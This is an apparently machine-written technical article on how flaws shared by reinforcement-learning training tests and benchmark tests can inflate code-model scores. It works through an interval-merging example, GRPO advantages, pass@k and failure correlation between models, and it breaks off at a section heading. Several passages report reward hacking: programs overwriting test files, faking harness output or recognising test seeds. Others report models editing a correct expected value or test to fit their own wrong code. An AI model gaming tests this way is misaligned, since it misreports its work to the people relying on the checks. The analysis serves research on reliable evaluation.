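# Shared Blind Spots of Training Tests and Benchmark Tests in Reinforcement Learning for Code

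## How tests train and score code models

Language models that write programs learn much of that skill through reinforcement learning. The model writes programs, tests are run on them, and training makes the model more likely to write programs that pass. Developers then score the trained model on a benchmark, a separate set of problems with its own tests. A higher score may mean that the model writes correct programs more often, or only that more of its programs pass tests.

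*Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a general-purpose language model, gives a typical example of tests being used for both training and scoring. During a training stage on 29,405 programming problems, the average reward, which here equals the share of sampled programs that passed their tests, rose from 0.26 to 0.42. The model's score on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems, also rose, from 68.6 to 75.9 percent. The model may well have become better at programming, but both numbers measure how often its programs passed tests, and a wrong program can pass if the tests miss its error.

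### What a test checks

A *unit test* runs a program on one input and compares the result with an *expected output*, the answer the program should return. In Python, a unit test is often a single line. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), for example, prescribes the format `assert func(*args) == answer` for its test-writing model. A *test suite* is a collection of unit tests, and a program passes the suite if it passes every test.

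Take a function that receives a list of intervals and must merge the ones that overlap. JuliaLang's *56. Merge Intervals* reproduces this exercise from the practice site LeetCode, and an example in it settles the awkward case: [1,4] and [4,5] count as overlapping and become [1,5]. By the same rule, [1,2] and [2,3] must become [1,3]. Suppose the *coder*, the model that writes the programs, produces this:

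```python
def merge(intervals):
    merged = []
    for start, end in sorted(intervals):
        if merged and start < merged[-1][1]:
            merged[-1][1] = max(merged[-1][1], end)
        else:
            merged.append([start, end])
    return merged
```

The function sorts the intervals, then extends the last merged interval whenever the next one starts before it ends. The fourth line uses `<` where it should use `<=`, so an interval that starts exactly where the previous one ends stays separate. AlgoMaster, an interview preparation site, describes touching intervals as a frequent cause of off-by-one bugs.

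| Input | Expected output | Output of the coder's program | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1,3], [2,6], [8,10] | [1,6], [8,10] | [1,6], [8,10] | pass |
| [1,2], [4,5] | [1,2], [4,5] | [1,2], [4,5] | pass |
| [1,2], [2,3], [1,5] | [1,5] | [1,5] | pass |
| [1,2], [2,3] | [1,3] | [1,2], [2,3] | fail |

Only the last test catches the error. The first runs every line of the function, so a tool that measures how much code the tests run would report full coverage. The third contains a touching pair, but the interval [1,5] covers both and hides the mistake. Liang, Gan and colleagues make the same point in *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) about a function that must return a sorted list without modifying its input. A test can run every line and confirm that the result is sorted without checking whether the input was modified.

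More tests help, but no finite number of them proves a program correct, because someone could always write a program that stores the tested inputs with their expected outputs and returns nonsense for everything else. Less contrived errors can be just as hard to find by chance. The LeetCode exercise allows endpoints from 0 to 10,000, which makes about 2.5 quadrillion possible lists of just two intervals, and the intervals touch in roughly one in 7,500 of those lists. Fifty tests drawn at random from them would miss the coder's error more than 99 percent of the time. A person who had read the exercise carefully would write the right test straight away, so the number of tests in a suite matters less than whether its writer thought of the case.

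A *verifier* is anything that accepts or rejects a program, and for code it is usually a test suite. It can make two kinds of error. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of such errors by Gupta and Joshi (2026), uses *false positive* for a wrong program that the verifier accepts and *false negative* for a correct program that it rejects. The strict-comparison program is a false positive for any suite made up of the first three tests above.

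False negatives often come from wrong expected outputs. To produce these outputs, developers commonly run a *reference solution*, a program they assume is correct, on each input. If the reference solution uses the strict comparison, the expected output for [1,2] and [2,3] becomes two separate intervals. The suite then rejects every correct program and accepts the faulty one. In other tasks, the strict comparison is correct. *Disassembling Obfuscated Executables with LLM* (2024), for example, groups ranges of machine-code addresses with an algorithm that deliberately keeps touching ranges apart. The right comparison depends on the specification and can't be determined from the code alone.

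### From verdicts to rewards

In each round of reinforcement learning on code, the model receives a problem and writes several programs for it (64 for *Rufus-Air*). A sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted code, runs each program against the *training tests*, which determine the reward. In the simplest scheme, the reward is 1 if the program passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. According to *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026), this reward is reliable only when the test suite is complete and its expected outputs are trustworthy.

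The next step compares the programs with one another. A widely used method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), with which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained their reasoning models on 16 sampled outputs per question. GRPO assigns the *i*-th output in a group of *G* an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

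where *r* stands for the reward and std for the standard deviation. The training step then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lower it for those with a negative one, with a clipping rule that limits how far a single update can go.

Suppose the coder writes eight programs for the interval problem. Three are correct, two use the strict comparison, and three crash. If the suite lacks a test like the last one in the table, five programs earn a reward of 1 and three earn 0. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Adding the missing test makes the two strict programs fail, and the advantages change as follows.

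| Programs in the group | Advantage without the touching test | Advantage with it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 correct | +0.77 | +1.29 |
| 2 with the strict comparison | +0.77 | −0.77 |
| 3 that crash | −1.29 | −0.77 |

Without the test, the wrong programs receive the same reward as the correct ones, so training makes both more likely and the programs that crash less likely. Gupta and Joshi make the more general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

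Training reinforces the error on a given problem only when some other program in the group scores lower. If all eight programs were either correct or wrong only in the strict comparison, all eight would earn 1, which would also be the group mean. The problem would then contribute nothing to the update, and the error would survive without being reinforced.

Developers vary these details. For *Olmo 3* (2025), an open family of language models, the Allen Institute for AI also tried a reward equal to the percentage of tests that a program passes. Under that rule, the strict program would earn 0.75 instead of 0 on the four tests in the first table. On the first three alone, it would earn the full reward under either rule. The *Olmo 3* recipe also omits the division by the standard deviation, because it inflates the advantages on problems that nearly all or nearly none of the sampled programs solve.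 The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same side effect. In the example, omitting the division would shrink the advantage of the two wrong programs from 0.77 to 0.375, but it would still be positive and equal to that of the correct ones.

### Who writes the training tests

Training at this scale needs tests for thousands of problems, and good tests take people a long time to write. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, consider expert-written tests the most accurate but far too expensive for large training sets. Wang and colleagues write that even carefully curated problems typically come with only three to five tests, and that a fixed suite does not get harder as the coder improves.

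Models now write many of the tests. The *tester* is the model, or the role of a model, that writes them, and some systems train it together with the coder. Half of the problems in the *Rufus-Air* coding stage come from a synthetic collection with machine-evolved tests. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) lists ACECode-87K, which has synthetic test suites, among the datasets for reinforcement learning on code.

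Zhang and colleagues distinguish two ways of producing such tests. In the first, the tester writes the input and the expected output directly. *RLAnything* (2026) does this with a prompt that instructs the model to start from an input it can handle reliably and compute the output step by step, warning that answers written without this process are often inaccurate. This is sensible advice for avoiding false negatives, but it probably also steers the tester towards easy inputs. In the second, the model writes a generator program that produces many inputs at once, and a reference solution can then supply the outputs. This makes large inputs easy to produce, but a rare case like the touching pair is no more likely to appear unless the generator is designed to produce it.

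Developers filter the results using programs that may themselves be wrong. For several of its datasets, the *Olmo 3* pipeline has a model rewrite the problem, write a solution and write tests. It keeps a problem if the solution passes more than 80 percent of the tests, and deletes the tests that the solution fails. In the running example, if the generated solution uses the strict comparison and one test in ten checks a touching pair correctly, the solution passes 90 percent of the tests. The problem then stays in the training set, and the filter removes the only test that would have exposed the error. The same rule also removes tests with wrong expected outputs, which is its purpose.

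A different screen in *Rufus-Air* keeps a problem only if a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, passes the problem's tests at least once. This removes test suites that no program can pass, but not those that accept incorrect programs, since those are the easiest to pass.

Developers need both known-correct and known-wrong programs to look for errors in both directions. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) explains that a suite can't be checked for false positives without known-wrong programs, and its tests can't be validated by running them without known-correct ones. Requiring both kinds of program reduced that dataset to 6,706 problems, and further validation and filtering reduced it to 2,723. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) takes the cruder precaution of discarding problems with fewer than five tests, on the grounds that wrong programs pass small suites more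 easily. Wang and colleagues instead repair tests by running each generated input through a known solution and replacing any wrong expected output with the solution's output. This corrects the expected outputs but leaves the choice of inputs to the tester.

### How a benchmark score comes about

Benchmarks for code rely on tests because comparing a program's text with a reference solution reveals little about whether the program works. Two correct programs can look completely different. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that wrong programs often resembled the reference text more closely than correct ones did. They therefore counted a program as correct if it passed a set of unit tests, and released HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 tests each.

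Their measure, *pass@k*, estimates the chance that at least one of *k* sampled programs passes. The evaluator draws *n* programs for a problem, counts the number *c* that pass all the *benchmark tests*, and computes

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

before averaging over problems. The fraction is the probability that *k* programs picked from the *n* all come from the failing ones. For *k* = 1 the formula reduces to *c*/*n*, the plain share of programs that pass, and this pass@1 is the number that most comparisons of code models quote.

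Pass@1 and pass@8 can change by different amounts. In the *Rufus-Air* coding stage, pass@1 rose by 7.3 points, but pass@8 rose by only 2.3, from 85.1 to 87.4. Before this stage, the model could already solve most of the benchmark problems within eight attempts, so much of the effect of training was to make passing programs more frequent. This is consistent with GRPO, which can only reinforce programs that the model already samples.

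Chen and colleagues call their estimator unbiased, and *CodeForge-MA* (2026), which still follows the HumanEval protocol, presents pass@1 as an unbiased measure of functional correctness. The estimate is unbiased for the probability of passing the tests, which can differ from the probability of being correct. Drawing more programs makes the estimate more precise but doesn't make up for missing tests. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) found that almost all scores dropped once HumanEval had 80 times as many tests. Suppose an evaluator draws 200 programs for the interval problem, of which 120 are correct, 30 use the strict comparison and 50 fail on ordinary inputs. Pass@1 is 60 percent if the benchmark tests include a touching pair and 75 percent if they don't. Drawing 20,000 programs instead would leave the second figure close to 75 percent.

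## Why shared blind spots make a benchmark gain ambiguous

A *blind spot* is a kind of error that a verifier always or almost always accepts. The strict comparison in the interval program is a blind spot for any suite that never isolates a touching pair. If the training tests and the benchmark tests both accept the same kind of error, they have a *shared blind spot*. Training then rewards the error and the benchmark counts it as a success, so a higher score can come from more correct programs or from more programs with that error.

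### Three kinds of blind spot

A suite can accept the strict program because it has no test with a touching pair, because it has the wrong expected output for such a pair, or because it compares outputs too loosely. The table shows the verdicts of four suites that differ only in how they handle the input [1,2], [2,3].

| How the suite treats [1,2], [2,3] | Correct program, which returns [1,3] | Strict program, which returns [1,2], [2,3] |
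|---|---|---|
| No test with this input | pass | pass |
| Expected output [1,2], [2,3] | fail | pass |
| Expected output [1,3], but the test compares only the total length covered | pass | pass |
| Expected output [1,3], exact comparison | pass | fail |

All three flaws occur in practice. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) had models write finite element code, which simulates how structures respond to loads. The models could run their own tests before submitting. The researchers collected 249 submissions that failed an independent evaluation and had other language models classify what was wrong with the testing done before each submission. A submission could fall into several categories.

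Untried inputs were the most common problem. In 73.1 percent of the failed submissions, the model's checks left out relevant shapes, loads or outputs. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, tested a structural dynamics solver only on a unit cube aligned with the axes, and the solver then failed on a distorted mesh. Inputs often go untried because of an assumption. A coder that assumes the intervals are already sorted will leave out the call to `sorted`, and a tester with the same assumption will write only sorted lists. *Verification Trap* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a false premise in the prompt led models to write fewer tests with unsorted lists, which could have exposed the false premise.

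In 28.5 percent of the cases, the code and the reference calculations shared an error or an unchecked assumption. For example, Kimi K3 used the same wrong interpretation of a material parameter in its program and in its expected results. Its own tests passed, but four of the five benchmark checks failed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) explains that tests from the process that wrote the code confirm what that process expected, which may differ from what the task requires. In 12 percent of the cases, the model later changed a test, or its reading of the result, to fit the program. Kimi K3 once replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its incorrect output.

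Only 4.4 percent of the cases involved comparisons too permissive to detect meaningful numerical errors. In one, GPT-5.6 Luna allowed a tolerance larger than the displacement it was testing for, so a program that always returned zero would have passed. But Hamdi and colleagues use a separate category for cases where a model checked a general property, such as the symmetry of a matrix, and took it as proof of a correct result. That category covers 70.3 percent of the cases and would include the total-length check in the table. If such checks count as loose comparisons, then loose comparisons are about as common as untried inputs.

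These percentages describe only errors that the independent evaluation caught. The 249 cases exclude any error that both the model's tests and the evaluation missed because of a shared blind spot.

The three flaws affect training differently. In the earlier group of eight programs, a suite that never tried an isolated touching pair gave the three correct and the two strict programs the same advantage, +0.77, so training did not favor the correct ones. If a test instead has the wrong expected output, only the two strict programs earn a reward. Their advantage rises to +1.73, and the correct programs receive −0.58, the same as the programs that crash, so training pushes the coder away from the right answer.

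The loose comparison gives the same rewards as the untried input in this group, but it accepts more programs. A program that returned a single interval from 0 to the total length would pass on every input, so adding inputs doesn't repair a loose comparison. A single quality score for a test suite can therefore be misleading. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) scores model-written tests separately for boundary inputs, the branches they run and the strength of their checks, because the usual totals don't show which of these is missing.

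### How two suites come to share a blind spot

A benchmark can share a blind spot with the training tests without repeating the tester's mistake. Suppose the tester believes that touching intervals should stay separate and writes a test that requires it. The benchmark writer knows the right rule, has a correct reference solution and uses exact comparisons, but never includes an isolated touching pair. Every benchmark test is valid, but both suites accept the strict program.

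Two suites can share a blind spot even if different people wrote them. If each suite contained fifty random two-interval lists, then about 98.7 percent of the time both would miss the case where the intervals touch. The lists are drawn independently, but both suites have the same blind spot because random generation rarely produces touching intervals. A second suite helps only if its inputs are chosen by a different method.

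Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, a system for auditing programs that have passed a benchmark, put this in terms of sets. Let *B(P)* be the behaviour that a task requires and *B(T)* the behaviour that its tests check. A program that passes is guaranteed to agree with the task only on *B(T)*, so any remaining defects lie in the part of *B(P)* outside *B(T)*. Extending this to two suites, the defects that both can miss lie in

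$$B(P) \setminus \big(B(T_{\text{train}}) \cup B(T_{\text{bench}})\big)$$

The formula covers untried inputs. It assumes that tests check only behaviour the task requires, and a wrong expected output breaks that assumption. In that case, the training tests cover the touching pair but reward the wrong behaviour on it.

The formula also describes two suites for one problem, whereas training and benchmark problems are normally different. The suites therefore miss the same kind of error rather than the same wrong program. A coder that was rewarded for using strict comparisons on intervals might also use them for meeting schedules or page ranges. If it doesn't, the errors are confined to the training problems and don't affect the benchmark score.

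### Leakage, tampering and noise

A high score can be misleading for other reasons that need different remedies. One is *leakage*, where the model has access to benchmark answers through its training data or the material supplied with the task. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired benchmark of software engineering tasks, separates patches that pass because the task description contains the solution from patches that pass because the tests are too weak. It also notes that two benchmarks supplied copies of code repositories that included later changes containing the fix.

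A leaked solution is usually correct, so a coder that reproduces it gets the benchmark problem right but may be no better at other problems. New problems would reveal this, even if their tests were no better than the old ones. A shared blind spot would stay hidden on new problems with the same kind of tests, but better tests on the old problems could reveal it.

Leakage can also make a useless reward look effective. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a set of mathematics problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. When given the first 60 percent of each problem, the same model could fill in the rest of more than half of them, which suggests it had seen them before. Researchers still dispute how much of the gain leakage explains.

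*Tampering* means defeating the machinery around the tests. A program might overwrite the test file, or print the expected text for a harness that treats printed text as a returned value. That harness flaw is one of the verifier bugs that Ray (2026) deliberately built for study in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*. A related trick is to recognise the test. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) found a program that identified the test's random seeds and returned answers from a stored table. Such programs are wrong but pass, so they count as hidden errors in the accounting below. They differ from what Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, calls natural false positives, which look like honest attempts but are incorrect. The strict comparison is a natural false positive. It would still pass in a perfectly secure sandbox, and a reviewer looking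 for signs of cheating would find none.

*Random noise* in the reward is less dangerous than either. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error random if its probability depends on nothing about the problem or the output except whether the program is correct. A sandbox that passed one wrong program in ten by chance would pass crashing programs as often as strict ones, so the coder could not learn to trigger the error. A blind spot rewards the same mistake each time, so the coder can learn to make it more often.

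Training often works despite considerable noise in the rewards. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi report, a model reached 72.0 percent accuracy with the rewards flipped on 40 percent of the questions, compared with 75.9 percent without flips. But another model collapsed when the researchers flipped 30 percent. These results are weak evidence about blind spots, even ones with the same overall error rate.

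### The argument

The case for doubting a benchmark gain has three premises:

1. The training tests accept some of the errors that the coder makes.
2. Training can raise the share of programs with those errors.
3. The benchmark tests accept those errors too.

If all three hold, the score rises by the same amount whether the additional passing programs are correct or contain the error the tests accept. The gain is therefore consistent with both real improvement and *verifier drift*, a growing gap between what the reward accepts and what is correct.

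Each premise has some direct evidence. For the first, Rajan examined 873 coding-agent runs from a training set limited to runs that had passed their tests, and a model-based review classified 6.9 percent as wrong fixes. For the second, Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with a verifier that accepted answers within a fixed relative error. By about step 50, the verifier accepted nearly every wrong answer. For the third, Yao and colleagues found violations of the task in 34.4 percent of 4,487 agent runs that had passed one of five benchmarks.

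The argument holds only if all three premises concern the *same* errors, so these findings do not establish its conclusion. The training tests might accept programs with incorrect strict comparisons, while the benchmark accepts programs that mishandle empty lists. Both suites would then have blind spots, but training would not inflate the benchmark score. Whether the errors coincide is a separate empirical question and probably the hardest part of the argument to establish. The main reason to expect some overlap is that similar methods of writing tests leave out similar inputs.

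The second premise is only that training *can* raise the share. As in the group of eight programs, GRPO can reinforce strict programs, but it also reinforces correct ones, which may become more common just as quickly. Zhang trained small models against weak tests for 400 steps and found no growth in the proportion of rewarded programs that stronger tests rejected. Weak training tests alone are therefore not enough evidence that drift has occurred.

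The premises concern benchmark problems as well as training problems. Even if training strengthens an error on the problems it uses, the error must carry over to the benchmark to affect the score. In the arithmetic experiment, the error carried over easily because an approximate answer earned a reward on every problem. A strict comparison, by contrast, helps only where a program compares endpoints, and the error might remain tied to the wording of a few exercises.

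### The accounting

Let *M* be the benchmark score, measured as pass@1, and let *C* be the share of sampled programs that are truly correct. The *hidden-error share*, *H*, is the share of all sampled programs that are wrong but pass the benchmark tests. If the tests never reject a correct program, then

$$M = C + H$$

*H* is a share of all programs, including those that fail. Studies often report the share of *passing* programs that are wrong, which is *H*/*M* and always at least as large as *H*. The 34.4 percent that Yao and colleagues found is a share of passing programs. Since 50.6 percent of all runs had passed, *H* is about 17.4 points, and the corrected score is 33.2 percent.

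Suppose two training runs start from the same model. Half of that model's programs are correct, and another 10 percent are wrong but pass. The last column gives the score on an *audit suite*, a set of checks that the developers keep out of training and build to be independent of the training tests. The suite accepts every correct program and rejects 80 percent of the hidden errors.

| | Truly correct, *C* | Hidden errors, *H* | Benchmark score, *M* | Audit score |
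|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of both runs | 50 | 10 | 60 | 52 |
| End of run A | 60 | 10 | 70 | 62 |
| End of run B | 50 | 20 | 70 | 54 |

Both runs gain 10 points on the benchmark because the share of programs that visibly fail drops from 40 to 30 percent. In run A, correct programs replace those failures, so the gain is entirely real. In run B, the programs that replace them have errors the benchmark misses, and the coder writes no more correct programs than before.

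Run B may still have improved the programs. One that used to crash and now fails only on touching intervals is more useful for some purposes, but more dangerous for others because nobody notices the failure. It is still incorrect, and a reader who takes pass@1 as the rate of correct programs would be wrong by 20 points.

The audit suite distinguishes the runs because it rejects most of the hidden errors. If it rejects a fraction *d* of them, the audit score is *C* + (1 − *d*)*H*, and the benchmark gain exceeds the audit gain by *d* times the growth in *H*. This excess is 0 for run A and 8 points for run B.

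This depends on the audit suite catching the errors that training *added*. Suppose it rejects 8 of the original 10 points of hidden errors in run B but none of the 10 new ones. Run B would then score 50 + 2 + 10 = 62, the same as run A. An audit suite can therefore catch most of the starting model's errors and still miss the errors that training adds.

One might try to correct the score with a known error rate instead. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, do this for language models that grade answers, and the same algebra applies to tests. Let α be the fraction of wrong programs that pass and β the fraction of correct programs that fail. Then

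$$M = (1-\beta)\,C + \alpha\,(1-C)$$

If α and β stay fixed and add up to less than 1, the score rises only when *C* rises. The real gain is then the measured gain divided by 1 − α − β. So, apart from sampling error, random noise alone doesn't make a gain ambiguous.

With a blind spot, α can change during training. At the start of the two runs, 10 of the 50 points of wrong programs pass, so α is 20 percent. Applying that rate to the final score of 70 gives an estimated *C* of 62.5 for both runs, which is 2.5 points too high for run A and 12.5 points too high for run B. The true rates at the end are 25 percent for run A and 40 percent for run B. Someone who measured α carefully before training and reused it afterwards would therefore report a 12.5-point gain in *C* for run B, when its *C* did not change.

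Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a comparable failure with a real judge. The judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured as 1 − α − β, was 0.09 for one model's biology answers and 0.38 for another's. Using the same error rates for both models can reverse the sign of the estimated difference between them, as it did in one of Fiedler's comparisons. A coder before and after training is also two different models, so anyone correcting its scores needs to measure the error rates for each.

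The identity changes once the tests produce false negatives. Let *N* be the share of all sampled programs that are correct but fail the benchmark tests. The full identity is

$$M = C + H - N$$

A gain can now come from a third source, a fall in *N*. The coder may learn a convention that the tests require, so that its correct programs stop failing. Egashira and colleagues saw an extreme case in training, where the verifier rejected all correct answers in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and its rewards rose partly because the verifier no longer rejected its correct answers.

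The worst case is when the training tests and the benchmark tests have the same wrong expected output. Suppose 10 percent of the programs are correct but fail because the benchmark expects touching intervals to stay separate, and training turns them all into strict programs. *C* falls by 10 points, *H* rises by 10 and *N* falls by 10, so the score rises by 10 points even though the coder has become worse.

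### What the score can still establish

It is too strong to say that a benchmark can never distinguish improvement from drift. If the tests have no false negatives, the real gain is the measured gain minus the change in *H*. Since *H* can't have started below zero, it follows that

$$\Delta C \;\geq\; \Delta M - H_{\text{end}}$$

where Δ stands for the change over training. A 10-point gain with a final *H* of at most 4 guarantees a real gain of at least 6 points. The starting value of *H* isn't needed, though knowing it would give a tighter result. With false negatives, one must also subtract the starting value of *N*, because the whole of that share might have turned into passes. If up to 3 percent of the programs were correct but rejected at the start, the guaranteed gain drops from 6 points to 3.

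The runs in the table show how the guarantee fails. If one knows only that the final *H* is at most 20, the bound is 10 − 20 = −10, which is compatible with improvement, no change or decline. If one knows nothing about *H*, it is limited only by the score, since hidden errors can't outnumber passing programs. In this situation, a gain is not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

The benchmark's results can't provide a better limit on *H*, because every hidden error has, by definition, passed. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of language models that monitor transaction agents, similarly argues that a judge's report of no failures sets no upper limit on the true failure rate without independent human data. Bounding *H* requires checking passing programs by other means.

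The size of the gain matters too. *Rufus-Air* rose from 68.6 to 75.9 on LiveCodeBench. Ignoring false negatives, the scores alone guarantee a real improvement only if the final *H* is below 7.3 points, meaning that fewer than about one in ten passing programs are wrong. The true share may be higher. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took model-written solutions that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests and resubmitted them to LeetCode's own judge, which found errors in 20 percent of those for medium problems and 40 percent of those for hard ones. Their solutions came from earlier models, so these rates can't be applied directly to *Rufus-Air*, but both are well above one in ten.

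Still, the lack of a guarantee is not evidence of drift. Suppose 20 percent of the passing *Rufus-Air* programs were wrong both before and after training. The share of correct programs would then have risen from 54.9 to 60.7 percent, a real gain of 5.8 points. To erase that gain, the wrong share of passing programs would have had to rise from 20 to about 28 percent during that training stage. The published scores can't rule out such a rise, but an independent check of the passing programs could test for it.

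A wrong expected output in a training test lowers the benchmark score if the benchmark tests the same kind of input with the right output. In the earlier sample of 200 programs, 120 were correct, 30 were strict and 50 failed on ordinary inputs. If training turns 60 of the correct programs into strict ones, pass@1 falls from 60 to 30 percent on a benchmark with an isolated touching pair. On a benchmark without one, it stays at 75 percent, even though the number of correct programs has halved.

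Even in that case, the score doesn't rise. Drift produces a gain only if programs that used to fail visibly start to pass with errors that the benchmark misses. The average can still rise while scores fall on the few problems where the benchmark does include the touching case. Scores for individual problems, or for groups of problems with the same boundary condition, can show this damage when the overall score doesn't.

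## Whether a model's tests miss the errors in its own code

The argument for doubting a benchmark gain assumes that the training tests accept some of the coder's errors. There is reason to expect this if one model writes both the programs and the tests. Whatever led it to use `<` instead of `<=` in the interval program may also lead it to omit the touching pair from its tests, or to write the wrong expected output for it. Software engineers studied a similar problem decades ago, when they hoped separately written programs could check one another.

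### Why separately written programs fail together

In *N-version programming*, several teams each write a program to the same specification. The system runs all the versions on each input and returns the majority answer. If each version fails on 1 percent of inputs and the failures are independent, any two versions both fail on 0.01 percent of inputs.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, modelled why real programs do worse, even if the teams never speak to each other. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input *x*. Two separately written versions then both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)², and the average over all inputs is

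$$E[\theta^2] = E[\theta]^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

If failures were independent, the probability of a joint failure would be only the first term, E[θ]². Variance is never negative, so joint failures are at least as common as they would be under independence, and more common whenever the inputs differ in difficulty.

Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to versions that come from different development methods, A and B, each with its own hard inputs. The variance then becomes a covariance:

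$$E[\theta_A \theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \text{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

A covariance can be negative, so programs written with two methods that have different weaknesses can in principle fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose the interval programs face just two inputs, equally often. Programs written with method A usually handle the ordinary list but often fail on the touching pair, and the reverse is true for method B.

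| Probability of failure | Ordinary list | Touching pair | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program, method A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| One program, method B | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Two programs, both method A | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Two programs, one of each method | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Each program fails 30 percent of the time, so two programs would fail together 9 percent of the time if their failures were independent. Two programs from method A fail together 13 percent of the time, while two programs from different methods fail together only 5 percent of the time.

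The best-known test of independence is a 1986 experiment that Knight and Leveson describe in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They suspected that people working separately tend to make the same mistakes, for example in handling boundary conditions. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed, and 23 gave the right output on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. Yet as many as eight failed on the same input, and joint failures were far more common than they would be if the programs failed independently. The students also gave similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest, which fits the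 difficulty model.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with language models that can write, run and revise code. Of the 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. At least two of these programs failed on the same input for 429 of the million further inputs. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number would have been 115.36.

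Most of the failures came from the same mistake in geometry. Two conditions in the specification depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle also contains them. This mistake appeared in Python, Rust and Pascal programs. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

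Voting still reduced the mean number of failures, from 387.44 for single programs to 130.99 across all 17,296 possible groups of three. It seems to have corrected the mistakes that programs made alone, but a single shared mistake could account for nearly all the failures that remained. Eighteen programs failed on between 100 and 1,000 inputs, and no group of three failed on more than 419. If those 18 programs all failed on the same 419 inputs, and voting removed every other error, the groups would average 130.96 failures, close to the observed mean.

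### How far the failures of different models overlap

One specification with tricky geometry could be unusual. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 contest problems in five programming languages. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then compared the failures of the remaining programs in pairs.

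If program *i* fails *F<sub>i</sub>* of *T* tests and program *j* fails *F<sub>j</sub>*, independence predicts *E* = *F<sub>i</sub>F<sub>j</sub>*/*T* shared failures. The co-failure statistic compares this with the observed number, *O*:

$$Z = \frac{O - E}{\sqrt{\dfrac{F_i F_j (T-F_i)(T-F_j)}{T^2 (T-1)}}}$$

Two programs that each fail two of ten tests should share 0.4 failures on average. If they fail the same two tests, *Z* is 3. If they share one failure, *Z* is about 1.1, and if they share none, it is −0.75.

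The mean *Z* was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size. Part of this difference may be because *Z* can reach higher values when there are more tests, and each problem had about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones.

*Z* treats all tests as equally hard, so it rises both when an input is difficult for everyone and when two programs share a habit of one particular model. Comparing pairs of programs from the same model with pairs from different models helps to separate these causes. On ordinary tests, *Z* was only 0.36 higher for same-model pairs, and on edge cases it was 0.78 higher, so most of the overlap also exists between models. Changing the prompt, even to ask for an unconventional solution, made almost no difference.

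Nogueira and colleagues also worked out what the overlap costs. They divided the improvement from majority voting by the improvement that independent failures would have brought:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{R_{\text{vote}} - R_{\text{single}}}{R_{\text{independent}} - R_{\text{single}}}$$

Here *R* is the probability of passing every test for a problem. Groups of three programs achieved 0.43 of the possible gain, and groups of five achieved 0.44. When all the programs came from one model, the figures fell to 0.27 and 0.24. Programs from two different models are therefore better at exposing each other's errors than programs from a single model, but their errors are still far from independent.

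A tester that writes its own expected outputs is rather like a second programmer who solves the problem for only a few inputs. If the tester makes the same mistake as the coder on one of those inputs, the test accepts the wrong program. Co-failure is therefore evidence of how often expected outputs would repeat the coder's errors, though it somewhat overstates the risk, because two programs can fail on the same input with different wrong answers, and a test would still reject the program in that case. These experiments don't show which inputs a tester would choose, because the researchers supplied the inputs in all of them.

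### Tests written with the code in view

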